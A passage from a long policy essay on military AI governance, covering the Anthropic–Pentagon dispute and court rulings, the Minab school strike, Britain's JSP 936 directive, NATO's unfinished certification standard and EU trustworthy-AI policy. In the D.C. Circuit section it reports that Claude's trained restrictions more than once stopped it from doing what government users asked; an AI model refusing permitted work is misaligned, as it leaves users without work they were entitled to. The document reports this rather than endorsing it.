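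The Pentagon can waive the safeguard, but the defence authorization act for 2026 requires it to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days and give its reasons in unclassified form. Earlier acts require it to brief Congress after any change to the directive and to report yearly on approvals until the end of 2029.

The Barrier Removal Board also concentrates a lot of power in one office. The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, runs the board and oversees the CDAO. The under secretary is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. This repeats the Responsible AI Division's dual role at a much higher level, in a post that can waive the rules.

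### Half a testing office

The law did not fully protect testing either. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office oversees trials under realistic conditions and reports its findings to both Congress and the secretary. In 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after operational tests went badly.

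In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and "non-statutory" functions, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, less than 0.05 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

Supporters of the cut can point out that the office never did most of the testing, and that a central overseer can duplicate the work of the armed services' own test organisations, which still exist. But Congress wanted an outsider because the services also want their programmes to succeed. The law guarantees that the office has a director and duties, but not that it has enough people to examine AI systems that may change every month.

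### Two limits in a contract

The dispute over "any lawful use" began before the January strategy. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon later cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

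Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

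Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits were partly technical. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully obtain millions of pieces of information about people's movements and purchases, too many for any human staff to piece together, and a model could turn them into a file on each person. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it.

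According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But Anthropic had reason not to rely on the word "lawful", because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them, and what a military wants can change during a war.

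Anthropic saw its limit on autonomous weapons as a statement about what its product could safely do, like an aircraft maker telling an air force how much weight a wing will bear. The Pentagon saw it as an attempt to choose missions, which an aircraft maker doesn't get to do. Both views were partly right, since Anthropic gave both engineering and moral reasons for the limit and wanted a contractual ban instead of a warning.

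The Pentagon's best practical objection is that no commander would want to telephone a supplier in the middle of an attack. It arose from a meeting on 4 December where, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. The objection holds even if they meant this as a concession.

In January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Michael took the executive's questions as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

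### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

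On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

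Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the judges gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

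### Two laws, two answers

The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar words, but the differences decided a good deal:

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
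| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government had by then backed away from its main technical charge, that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was that it did not trust the company. Lin found that this distrust rested largely on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon, which made the designation unlawful retaliation for speech. She also found that officials had punished Anthropic without first giving it a hearing.

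Lin doubted that officials believed their own warning. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence a few days before he called it a danger. Government agencies had since worked with the company on its newer Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports she cited. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but she objected to the wider punishment.

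In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that the ruling gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty". If a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system, planners can't be sure the system will be available when they need it.

The appeals court largely agreed with that view. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. Lin had considered the same case and found no sign of malice or lasting dissatisfaction.

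Katsas held that the 2018 law didn't require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

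Katsas also explained why the Pentagon could do more than end its contract. Claude was also built into contractors' products, he reasoned, and Hegseth could choose a clean break over investigating every use by every prime contractor. This is a fair reason for going beyond termination. It doesn't justify a ban on business unrelated to the military, but Katsas was reviewing the exclusion under the 2018 law, not Hegseth's post.

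Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the company's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described a different kind of threat.

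Outside groups filed 15 briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon. The company's supporters included retired senior officers and, in a personal capacity, some employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. After Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon had used ethical principles to court engineers. In 2026 it tried to make Anthropic accept its terms by threatening the rest of the company's business, which may secure contracts but will do little to reassure engineers.

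Four days after the ruling, Anthropic joined five other companies in signing the White House Accord. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to accept the request, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

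### What a supplier can change

Michael warned in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in California contradicts this. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon or a contractor runs. The company can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

New versions are a more serious concern. Anthropic trains each one and shapes its values, and Katsas observed that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Lawfare reported that government lawyers worried about undisclosed guardrails. That worry is reasonable in principle, since testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, but the same could happen with any company's model.

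Testing is the obvious remedy for hidden biases. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluated each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why those evaluations would miss such biases. The January strategy undermines the Pentagon's own security case, because a department that wants to field every new model within 30 days depends heavily on its suppliers' latest training decisions. A thorough evaluation that took three months would finish two months after that deadline.

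Both sides claimed to be defending reliability. The Pentagon meant that a model should do the job whenever a commander gives a lawful order, while Anthropic meant that it should do the job correctly, which it said Claude could not do in autonomous warfare. Soldiers need both, but a commander will notice a refusal at once and may believe for some time that a strike on the wrong building succeeded.

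The dispute could also discourage suppliers from being frank. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from what Anthropic knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which a buyer needs to know. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because the company refused a contract term, and a supplier may still report weaknesses without demanding a ban. But a cautious sales manager who has read both rulings will probably not mention any weakness that sounds like an objection. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

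### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. In January he had announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would run on Pentagon networks, including classified ones. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said it had kept similar limits by other means. According to its published account, the contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Days later, the company said it and the Pentagon had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also planned to run its own safety systems and keep cleared staff involved.

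The weapons limit is therefore only as strong as the rules it refers to. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control in every case, and the Pentagon can amend or waive it, which would weaken OpenAI's limit without any change to the contract. The word "intentional" also matters because one of Anthropic's fears was that a model would collect more about Americans than its user intended.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and technical safeguards can sometimes achieve more than a contractual ban that nobody can enforce. Anthropic could not enforce its own contractual limits because it could not see how the military used Claude. But OpenAI's approach let the Pentagon say that it had conceded nothing beyond existing law and policy, which is probably why the Pentagon accepted it.

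### The school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still using Claude. The American military has confirmed it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and says humans made the final decisions. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 article in Newsweek, reported that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google left, helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, although many people would have worked in parallel, and planners may have prepared much of the list in advance.

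One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly included Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

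So nobody outside the investigation can say that AI caused the deaths, or that more testing would have prevented them. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the strike shows a limit of testing only the model. A model that performs perfectly on the data it receives will still recommend the wrong target if the data list a school as a military building. Assurance would also have to cover the age of the records and the time people have to check them. Using AI to strike faster gives those people more targets to check and, unless the force adds staff, less time for each.

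If a human approved the strike, as the military's general account implies, neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented it. The strike did not involve mass surveillance of Americans, and a weapon is not autonomous in the relevant sense when a person chooses the target. The contract dispute was about uses that both sides described as exceptional, while the ordinary use of AI to help people choose targets went ahead under terms Anthropic accepted.

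### What Congress has tried

Congress could settle some of these questions by statute. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon. Yet the nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorization act for 2026 mostly gave the department tasks and let it choose the standards.

One provision requires a team led by the CDAO to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including their compliance with ethical principles. This puts into law an idea that the January strategy left out. But the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. At one new model a month, the Pentagon could field two dozen models between the strategy and that deadline. The assessment requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could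 miss a targeting tool used by a small, specialised unit.

Another provision required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee must propose a policy for governing advanced AI, with ethical and technical guardrails, by 31 January 2027, but Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June, three months after the deadline for setting it up, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it.

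The proposals for 2027 go further. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). A Senate committee approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Kelly's provision becomes law, human authority over lethal force will no longer depend on a directive, and the Barrier Removal Board will have no power to waive it. Anthropic would also have less need to demand something similar in a contract.

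The same bill would encourage wider use of autonomous weapons. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, it would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust guardrails in the final act.

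## Britain and NATO: shared principles as a basis for fighting together

American decisions about responsible AI also affect allies whose forces fight alongside America's. The Pentagon wants to connect allied sensors, headquarters and weapons in one network, so a British radar picture might pass through British AI software on its way to an American ship. The ship's crew would have to decide how far to trust that picture. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's Responsible AI director, offered a solution in autumn 2024. If an ally certified a model through a process aligned with the American one, he said, "we may not have to run it through our process" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*).

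Accepting each other's certificates could spare NATO's 32 members a lot of testing. If each had one AI system that all the others wanted to use, and every member tested every system itself, the alliance would need 32 × 32 = 1,024 evaluations. With shared certificates, it would need only 32. Small countries would gain most, since Luxembourg could hardly test 31 foreign systems. But a fault that one country's testers missed could then enter all 32 armed forces, so every member would depend on the weakest testers whose work the alliance accepted.

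The other half of the argument concerns voters. Germany's parliament, for example, must approve combat deployments, and its members may ask whether a coalition's targeting software can distinguish a bus from a troop carrier. When NATO set up an AI review board, the first aim it listed was building trust with "publics, innovators and operational end users". It also expected safer and more interoperable systems to give the alliance "a qualitative advantage" over its competitors.

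In its 2024 directive, the UK Ministry of Defence argues that processes for increasing allies' trust in each other's AI "help to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and let decision-makers move faster. Kathleen Hicks used nearly the same words about the Pentagon's Pathway two years earlier. The argument has the same weakness when applied to allies, because a bad test result should increase hesitancy.

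### What the British directive requires

Britain's policy rests on five principles from the 2022 statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Government specialists in responsible technology helped to write them, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). In short:

- Human-centricity: assess the system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
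- Responsibility: establish which humans answer for the outcomes and how they exercise control.
- Understanding: make sure that the relevant people understand the system and its output well enough.
- Bias and harm mitigation: act early to reduce unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
- Reliability: demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

Human-centricity has no close equivalent among the Pentagon's five principles. Under the directive, JSP 936, teams must identify everyone the AI affects, including "targets of military action", and assess what it could do to them. A British team must therefore consider errors that harm foreign civilians, which it would have little reason to do if its only concern were adoption.

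JSP 936 spreads the work over the life of a system:

| Stage | What must happen | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | Take legal advice and rate the ethical risks | Project team |
| Design | Look for hazards, including faulty data, and decide which tasks people keep | Project team |
| Approval | Accept or refuse the risk | Depends on the risk rating |
| Testing | Check the model on data kept apart from its training data | Ideally a separate team |
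| Handover to a new organisation | Confirm who is accountable, then accept the risk of use | The old and new Responsible AI Senior Officers |
| Service | Withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it | Those responsible for operating it |

Each project receives one of five risk ratings. Projects rated minor or moderate can get approval within the Army, Navy or other organisation that runs them. Projects rated major go to a defence-wide committee, such as the one that approves large investments. Those rated severe or critical go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

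The rating depends on "residual" risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is normal in engineering, and it is practical because nearly every weapon would be a critical risk without its safeguards, and ministers can't approve them all. But it lets a team's confidence in its own safeguards determine who checks them. Suppose a tool for finding targets would rate as severe without safeguards. Its developers expect operators to catch most of its errors, so they rate it as moderate, and a local board approves it. If operators then trust the tool too much, the risk was actually severe, and no senior official saw it.

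The directive singles out AI in weapons and in "novel and contentious" applications. Its wording does not make clear whether every such project must go to the ministry's AI policy unit or only those with high ethical risk. Independent ethics assurance could catch a risk rating that is too low, but it is only recommended, and only for large or risky projects and for teams that build AI regularly.

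Britain also has rules for AI that crosses borders. Before British forces use foreign AI, the responsible officer "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI with a partner, the officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The weaker requirement is realistic, because Britain can't supervise another country's army. But British safeguards are therefore firmest for imported AI, most of which is likely to come from the United States.

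### Who has checked

The main public evidence of compliance is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises statements from the senior officers in 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. It describes the ministry's implementation as being at "a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so up to eight may not have, though a minority said they weren't using AI yet.

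Every officer's statement described a shortage of suitably qualified people, and the ministry called this the most significant challenge. The shortage makes it hard to accept the ministry's conclusion that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, because an organisation without enough people who understand AI will struggle to judge whether it is governing AI well. The organisations also reported a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms, which matters because JSP 936 relies on contracts to make suppliers prove their competence.

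The ministry says the directive has given teams more confidence to proceed and helped companies understand what the ministry wants. Both effects are plausible and would follow from the advantage argument. But *Laying the Groundwork* doesn't say how many AI systems the organisations have, how they rated them, or whether anyone refused or withdrew one. It also gives no budget for the work, although the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a comment at the panel's meeting that "Responsible AI is not free". *Laying the Groundwork* ends with a promise to carry out "the report's recommendations", but the published version has no list of them.

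No outside auditor appears to have done for JSP 936 what GAO did for the Pentagon's programme. Two parliamentary committees examined military AI, but too early to assess how the directive was working. A House of Lords committee reported on AI in weapons in December 2023, almost a year before the directive existed, and a Commons committee reported on defence AI in January 2025, when it was two months old. In the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers promised to work with allies so that unsafe or unethical uses of military AI are "identified, attributed and held to account". An outsider would find that difficult to do in Britain, because the second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a set of AI ethics cards made with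 the ministry's laboratory.

GAO found gaps in the Pentagon's programme because it asked about individual systems. Nobody can say whether Britain would do better.

### Ten times more lethal

In June 2025, four months after renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the British government published a Strategic Defence Review and accepted all 62 of its recommendations. John Healey, then the defence secretary, told MPs that the Army needed to become "10 times more lethal", according to the BBC's *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says*. Janes, a defence publisher, explained that the review's plan was to achieve this by combining more soldiers and armour with air defence, long-range weapons, AI and swarms of drones.

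Elke Schwarz, who objected to reducing responsibility to legal compliance, thinks these plans endanger even legal compliance. In an article for Queen Mary University of London, *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, Schwarz discusses the review's £1 billion "digital targeting web", which would connect weapons systems. The law of war forbids targeting civilians and requires planners to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. According to Schwarz, both duties require human judgement.

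Faster attacks make these duties harder to meet. Suppose an army attacks 100 targets in a day and staff spend ten minutes checking each one, which takes about 17 hours of work. At 1,000 targets a day, the checks would take about 167 hours, so the army would have to find ten times as many checkers, spend one minute on each target or let software do some of the checking. The law requires whatever checking is feasible rather than a set number of minutes, and a government that plans for a faster war without more checkers reduces how much checking its staff can feasibly do on each target.

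But "ten times more lethal" need not mean ten times as many attacks. An army that can destroy an invading force may deter the invasion, and a network that combines several sensors could identify targets better than one tired observer. The review also left in place JSP 936, which clearly covers software that recognises objects for reconnaissance. So the two policies don't contradict each other on paper. But ministers set a numerical target for lethality and none for how rarely the Army's AI should make mistakes, so officials may favour lethality when the two goals compete for staff.

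Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) argues that citizens, parliament and the media would have to think differently about risk. For example, it would not count a drone that becomes obsolete within months as a failure. That is sensible about financial risk, but it doesn't follow that people should worry less about a drone hitting the wrong building, and it would be easy to go from accepting the first risk to accepting the second. The Ministry of Defence has also set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to the front line by what its *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* calls "a fundamentally new approach".

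The Defence AI Centre has also published a practical handbook on JSP 936 for people who build, buy or use defence AI. The law firm Burges Salmon describes it as a guide to how the ministry expects them to produce evidence and assurance at each stage.

### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. NATO has published only a summary, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out. According to the summary, NATO and its members commit to six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles' stated purpose is to give the allies enough coherence "to enable interoperability".

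Five of NATO's six principles of 2021 closely follow the Pentagon's of 2020, and NATO added lawfulness. The British principles of 2022 are organised differently. "Understanding" covers much of what NATO calls explainability and traceability, and Britain deals with the law separately. These differences in wording probably matter little. The principles contain no test result or failure rate that allies could compare, which is a bigger problem. Italian and Norwegian officers could both honestly say that their software had "appropriate" transparency and mean different things.

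NATO's summary also warns that hostile states may use disinformation to make the public distrust military AI, and proposes to respond partly with "strategic communications". Such campaigns do happen, but people may also distrust military AI for good reasons. NATO would be in a better position to win their trust if it published its full strategy.

In July 2024 the allies revised the strategy, largely because of generative AI. Breaking Defense (2024) noted that the official summary again included few details. In it, NATO kept the six principles, called it "vital" to use the new technologies as soon as possible where they apply, and added a plan for an alliance-wide testing system. Nearly three years after promising that allied AI would be tested throughout its life, NATO also conceded that it needed a better understanding of what testing services, skilled testers and certification bodies its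 members had.

### The certificate due in 2023

Ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. NATO announced that the board's first task was to develop a "user-friendly Responsible AI certification standard". Johnson's argument depends on this standard, because without a common certificate one ally has nothing to accept from another.

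The board began work on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected it to finish by the end of that year. A senior NATO official still expected this in late November, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation from NATO headquarters, described the board's tasks without mentioning a finished standard, and listed AI being "still a black box" among the main challenges. In November 2024, eleven months after the deadline, Britain's directive said that the board "is developing" the standard. The long timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, includes the start of work on the standard but not its completion.

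NATO may have finished the standard without publishing it. If so, the standard can't do much to reassure the public, and companies can't design products to meet it.

| What NATO promised | What it has publicly shown by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A board to govern responsible AI | The board, which still exists |
| A certification standard by the end of 2023 | The start of work, but no completion |
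| Practical toolkits | One that it developed with the Pentagon, which is not public |
| Better data for AI | A Data Quality Framework, with a public version since August 2025 |
| A testing system for the whole alliance | A network of 182 test centres, in place before the 2024 revision, and a first testing campaign at a range for uncrewed systems in Latvia in March 2026 |

The data framework, which NATO (2025) calls a cornerstone of its digital transformation, could help a great deal, because two countries can't combine their data if they label it differently. The test centres are also real, although they belong to a programme that helps companies develop defence products.

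Even a finished certificate would have limits. NATO designed it as a process standard, which certifies how a team works, so a team might follow every step and still produce a model that misses one vehicle in ten. The board would also rely on project leaders to assess their own work. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard, but its members, whose armies own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, could choose whether to use it. The board's founding document also requires that its output not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

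The allies have also been connecting their systems by buying software. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven, the American platform that helped select targets in Iran. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, reports that the system links command systems across NATO's organisation. It reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, after a year of trials in several exercises. NATO's security board accredited it for the classified network, which the officer in charge said gave "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything".

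He was talking about network security, so he wasn't setting aside the principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined use cases". But the announcement mentions no certificate or assessment of responsible AI. Security accreditation establishes that a system protects secrets and resists intruders, but not how often a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and this platform can run any model. The allies obtained their most visible AI interoperability by buying the same product, without waiting for the standard that was supposed to make sharing possible.

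### From a principle to a requirement

The slow progress is understandable, because translating a principle into a requirement is difficult. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) address this problem in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, using the British principles as their example. They propose an independent ethics board with members from different fields. The board would divide a system's life into stages, work out what each principle requires at each stage, and then set criteria for balancing the principles when they conflict. JSP 936 sets out the stages and many of the requirements, but it mostly leaves the balancing to project teams working to deadlines.

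Traceability in ordinary software means that engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, and back again. If the requirement is to sound an alarm below 500 metres, somebody can point to the line that does so. But in a neural network that marks armoured vehicles in drone images, no line of code defines what a tank looks like. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that engineers often cannot trace requirements to code in such systems, so its directive requires teams to show that the training method and the data together achieve what the requirement intended.

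That makes the data more important. Teams must record the origin of the images from the point of collection and keep training, test and verification images separate. The images should come from sensors like those on the real drone, and rare vehicles may need to appear more often in the data than they do in the field. Anyone who reuses the model must be able to find out its known errors and the conditions its makers designed it for.

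A project team could turn this into a contract term:

*For every alert, the system stores the image, the model version, the score and the operator's decision for five years. For every model version, the supplier provides a record of where, when and with which sensor someone collected each training image, and who labelled it.*

The second sentence makes the directive's rules on data more specific, and the first applies the same idea to the tool's daily use. An inspector could establish that either requirement had not been met, which she could not do with "appropriately transparent". For example, she could choose 100 alerts at random and ask for their records. If all 100 were complete, she could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of all the records had gaps.

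Suppose the tool then marks a school bus as a troop carrier. The records might show that nearly all the buses in the training images were red double-deckers, so the fault lay with the people who chose the data. Or they might show that the score was low and the operator approved the alert anyway. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) applies military AI principles to three reconnaissance tools. One of these principles is that humans are ultimately responsible for outcomes because AI cannot be morally accountable. Investigators need records to apply this principle, because without them they can't identify the people responsible.

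JSP 936 requires teams to document the provenance of "all data" used in training and testing. The companies behind the leading language models don't disclose all the data they use, so a strict reading would rule these models out. The directive lets teams depart from requirements they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. Such departures will probably be common, and they will tend to involve the most capable models.

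Secrecy also causes difficulty between allies. A model trained on secret images must be classified at least as highly as the images. The records that would persuade an ally to trust the model may therefore be too secret to share. The ally could rely on a certificate without seeing the images, but only if it trusted whoever issued the certificate.

### When the largest ally changes course

NATO still lists its six principles, even though the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy ordered that contracts allow any lawful use. The alliance decides by consensus, so Washington could not delete the principles on its own, and the other members could not make it follow them. The wording is safe for now, but the common testing behind it is less secure, because NATO's toolkit was adapted from the Pentagon's and the American office that helped write it was badly short of staff in early 2026.

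Johnson's bargain depended on aligned processes. If the Pentagon fields each new model within 30 days of its release, and a British evaluation takes three months, Britain would have to use older versions than its main ally, accept American tests that may not cover the same questions, or depart from its own directive and record the risk. The officer who "must" be satisfied with foreign AI will be under pressure to approve it quickly.

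The two countries also differ over human control. British policy aims for "meaningful human control", while the American directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement, so the Pentagon could lawfully approve a weapon that Britain's ministry would have to reject. GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* summarises a study that a NATO research group published in January 2026, but the study doesn't oblige any member to change its policy.

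The other members could choose models whose makers disclose more, since NATO's Maven can already run models from France's Mistral as well as from America's Meta. In 2025 the allies also agreed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to bring new technology into service within 24 months at most, long enough for serious testing. The plan includes a request that members "accept risk", but also plans for NATO standards of approval "that build trust". Those standards would give the allies a second chance to produce something like the missing certificate.

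Allies have fought together without agreeing on which weapons are acceptable. Britain has renounced cluster munitions and the United States has not, but the treaty that bans them expressly allows its members to join operations with countries that still use them, as long as their own forces don't. So the claim that allies need shared principles before they can fight together is too strong, though shared tests would save them time and reduce some risks.

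An ally's AI is harder to avoid, however. A British officer can recognise a cluster bomb and refuse to load it, but if an American headquarters sends her a list of targets, she can't tell from the list which model helped to choose them, what data it was trained on or how long anyone spent checking them.

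## The European Union: trustworthy AI as an industrial and defence asset

Of NATO's 32 members, 23 also belong to the European Union, whose officials first presented trustworthy AI as a commercial advantage rather than a military one. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission, the EU's executive, argued that ethical AI would help European companies compete by establishing "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". European makers of aircraft, cars and medical equipment already had a reputation for safety, and the Commission hoped AI companies could earn one too.

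The plan relied on ethics guidelines that 52 outside experts had written for the Commission. The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. A company could check its products against a list of questions, but no law required it to. Fortune (2019) quoted Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for digital matters, calling ethical AI "a win-win proposition". It also reported that officials were not yet talking about binding rules.

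The argument was somewhat circular from the start. In a December 2018 draft, the expert group (AI HLEG) wrote that Europe could spread its ethical approach only if it was already competitive, and that the ethical approach was key to competitiveness. By May 2022 Ansip had become a member of the European Parliament and was putting more emphasis on investment. According to the ALDE Party's *European Parliament endorses roadmap for EU leadership on AI* (2022), he wanted the EU to invest far more "so we can have competitive solutions".

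### From guidelines to a law

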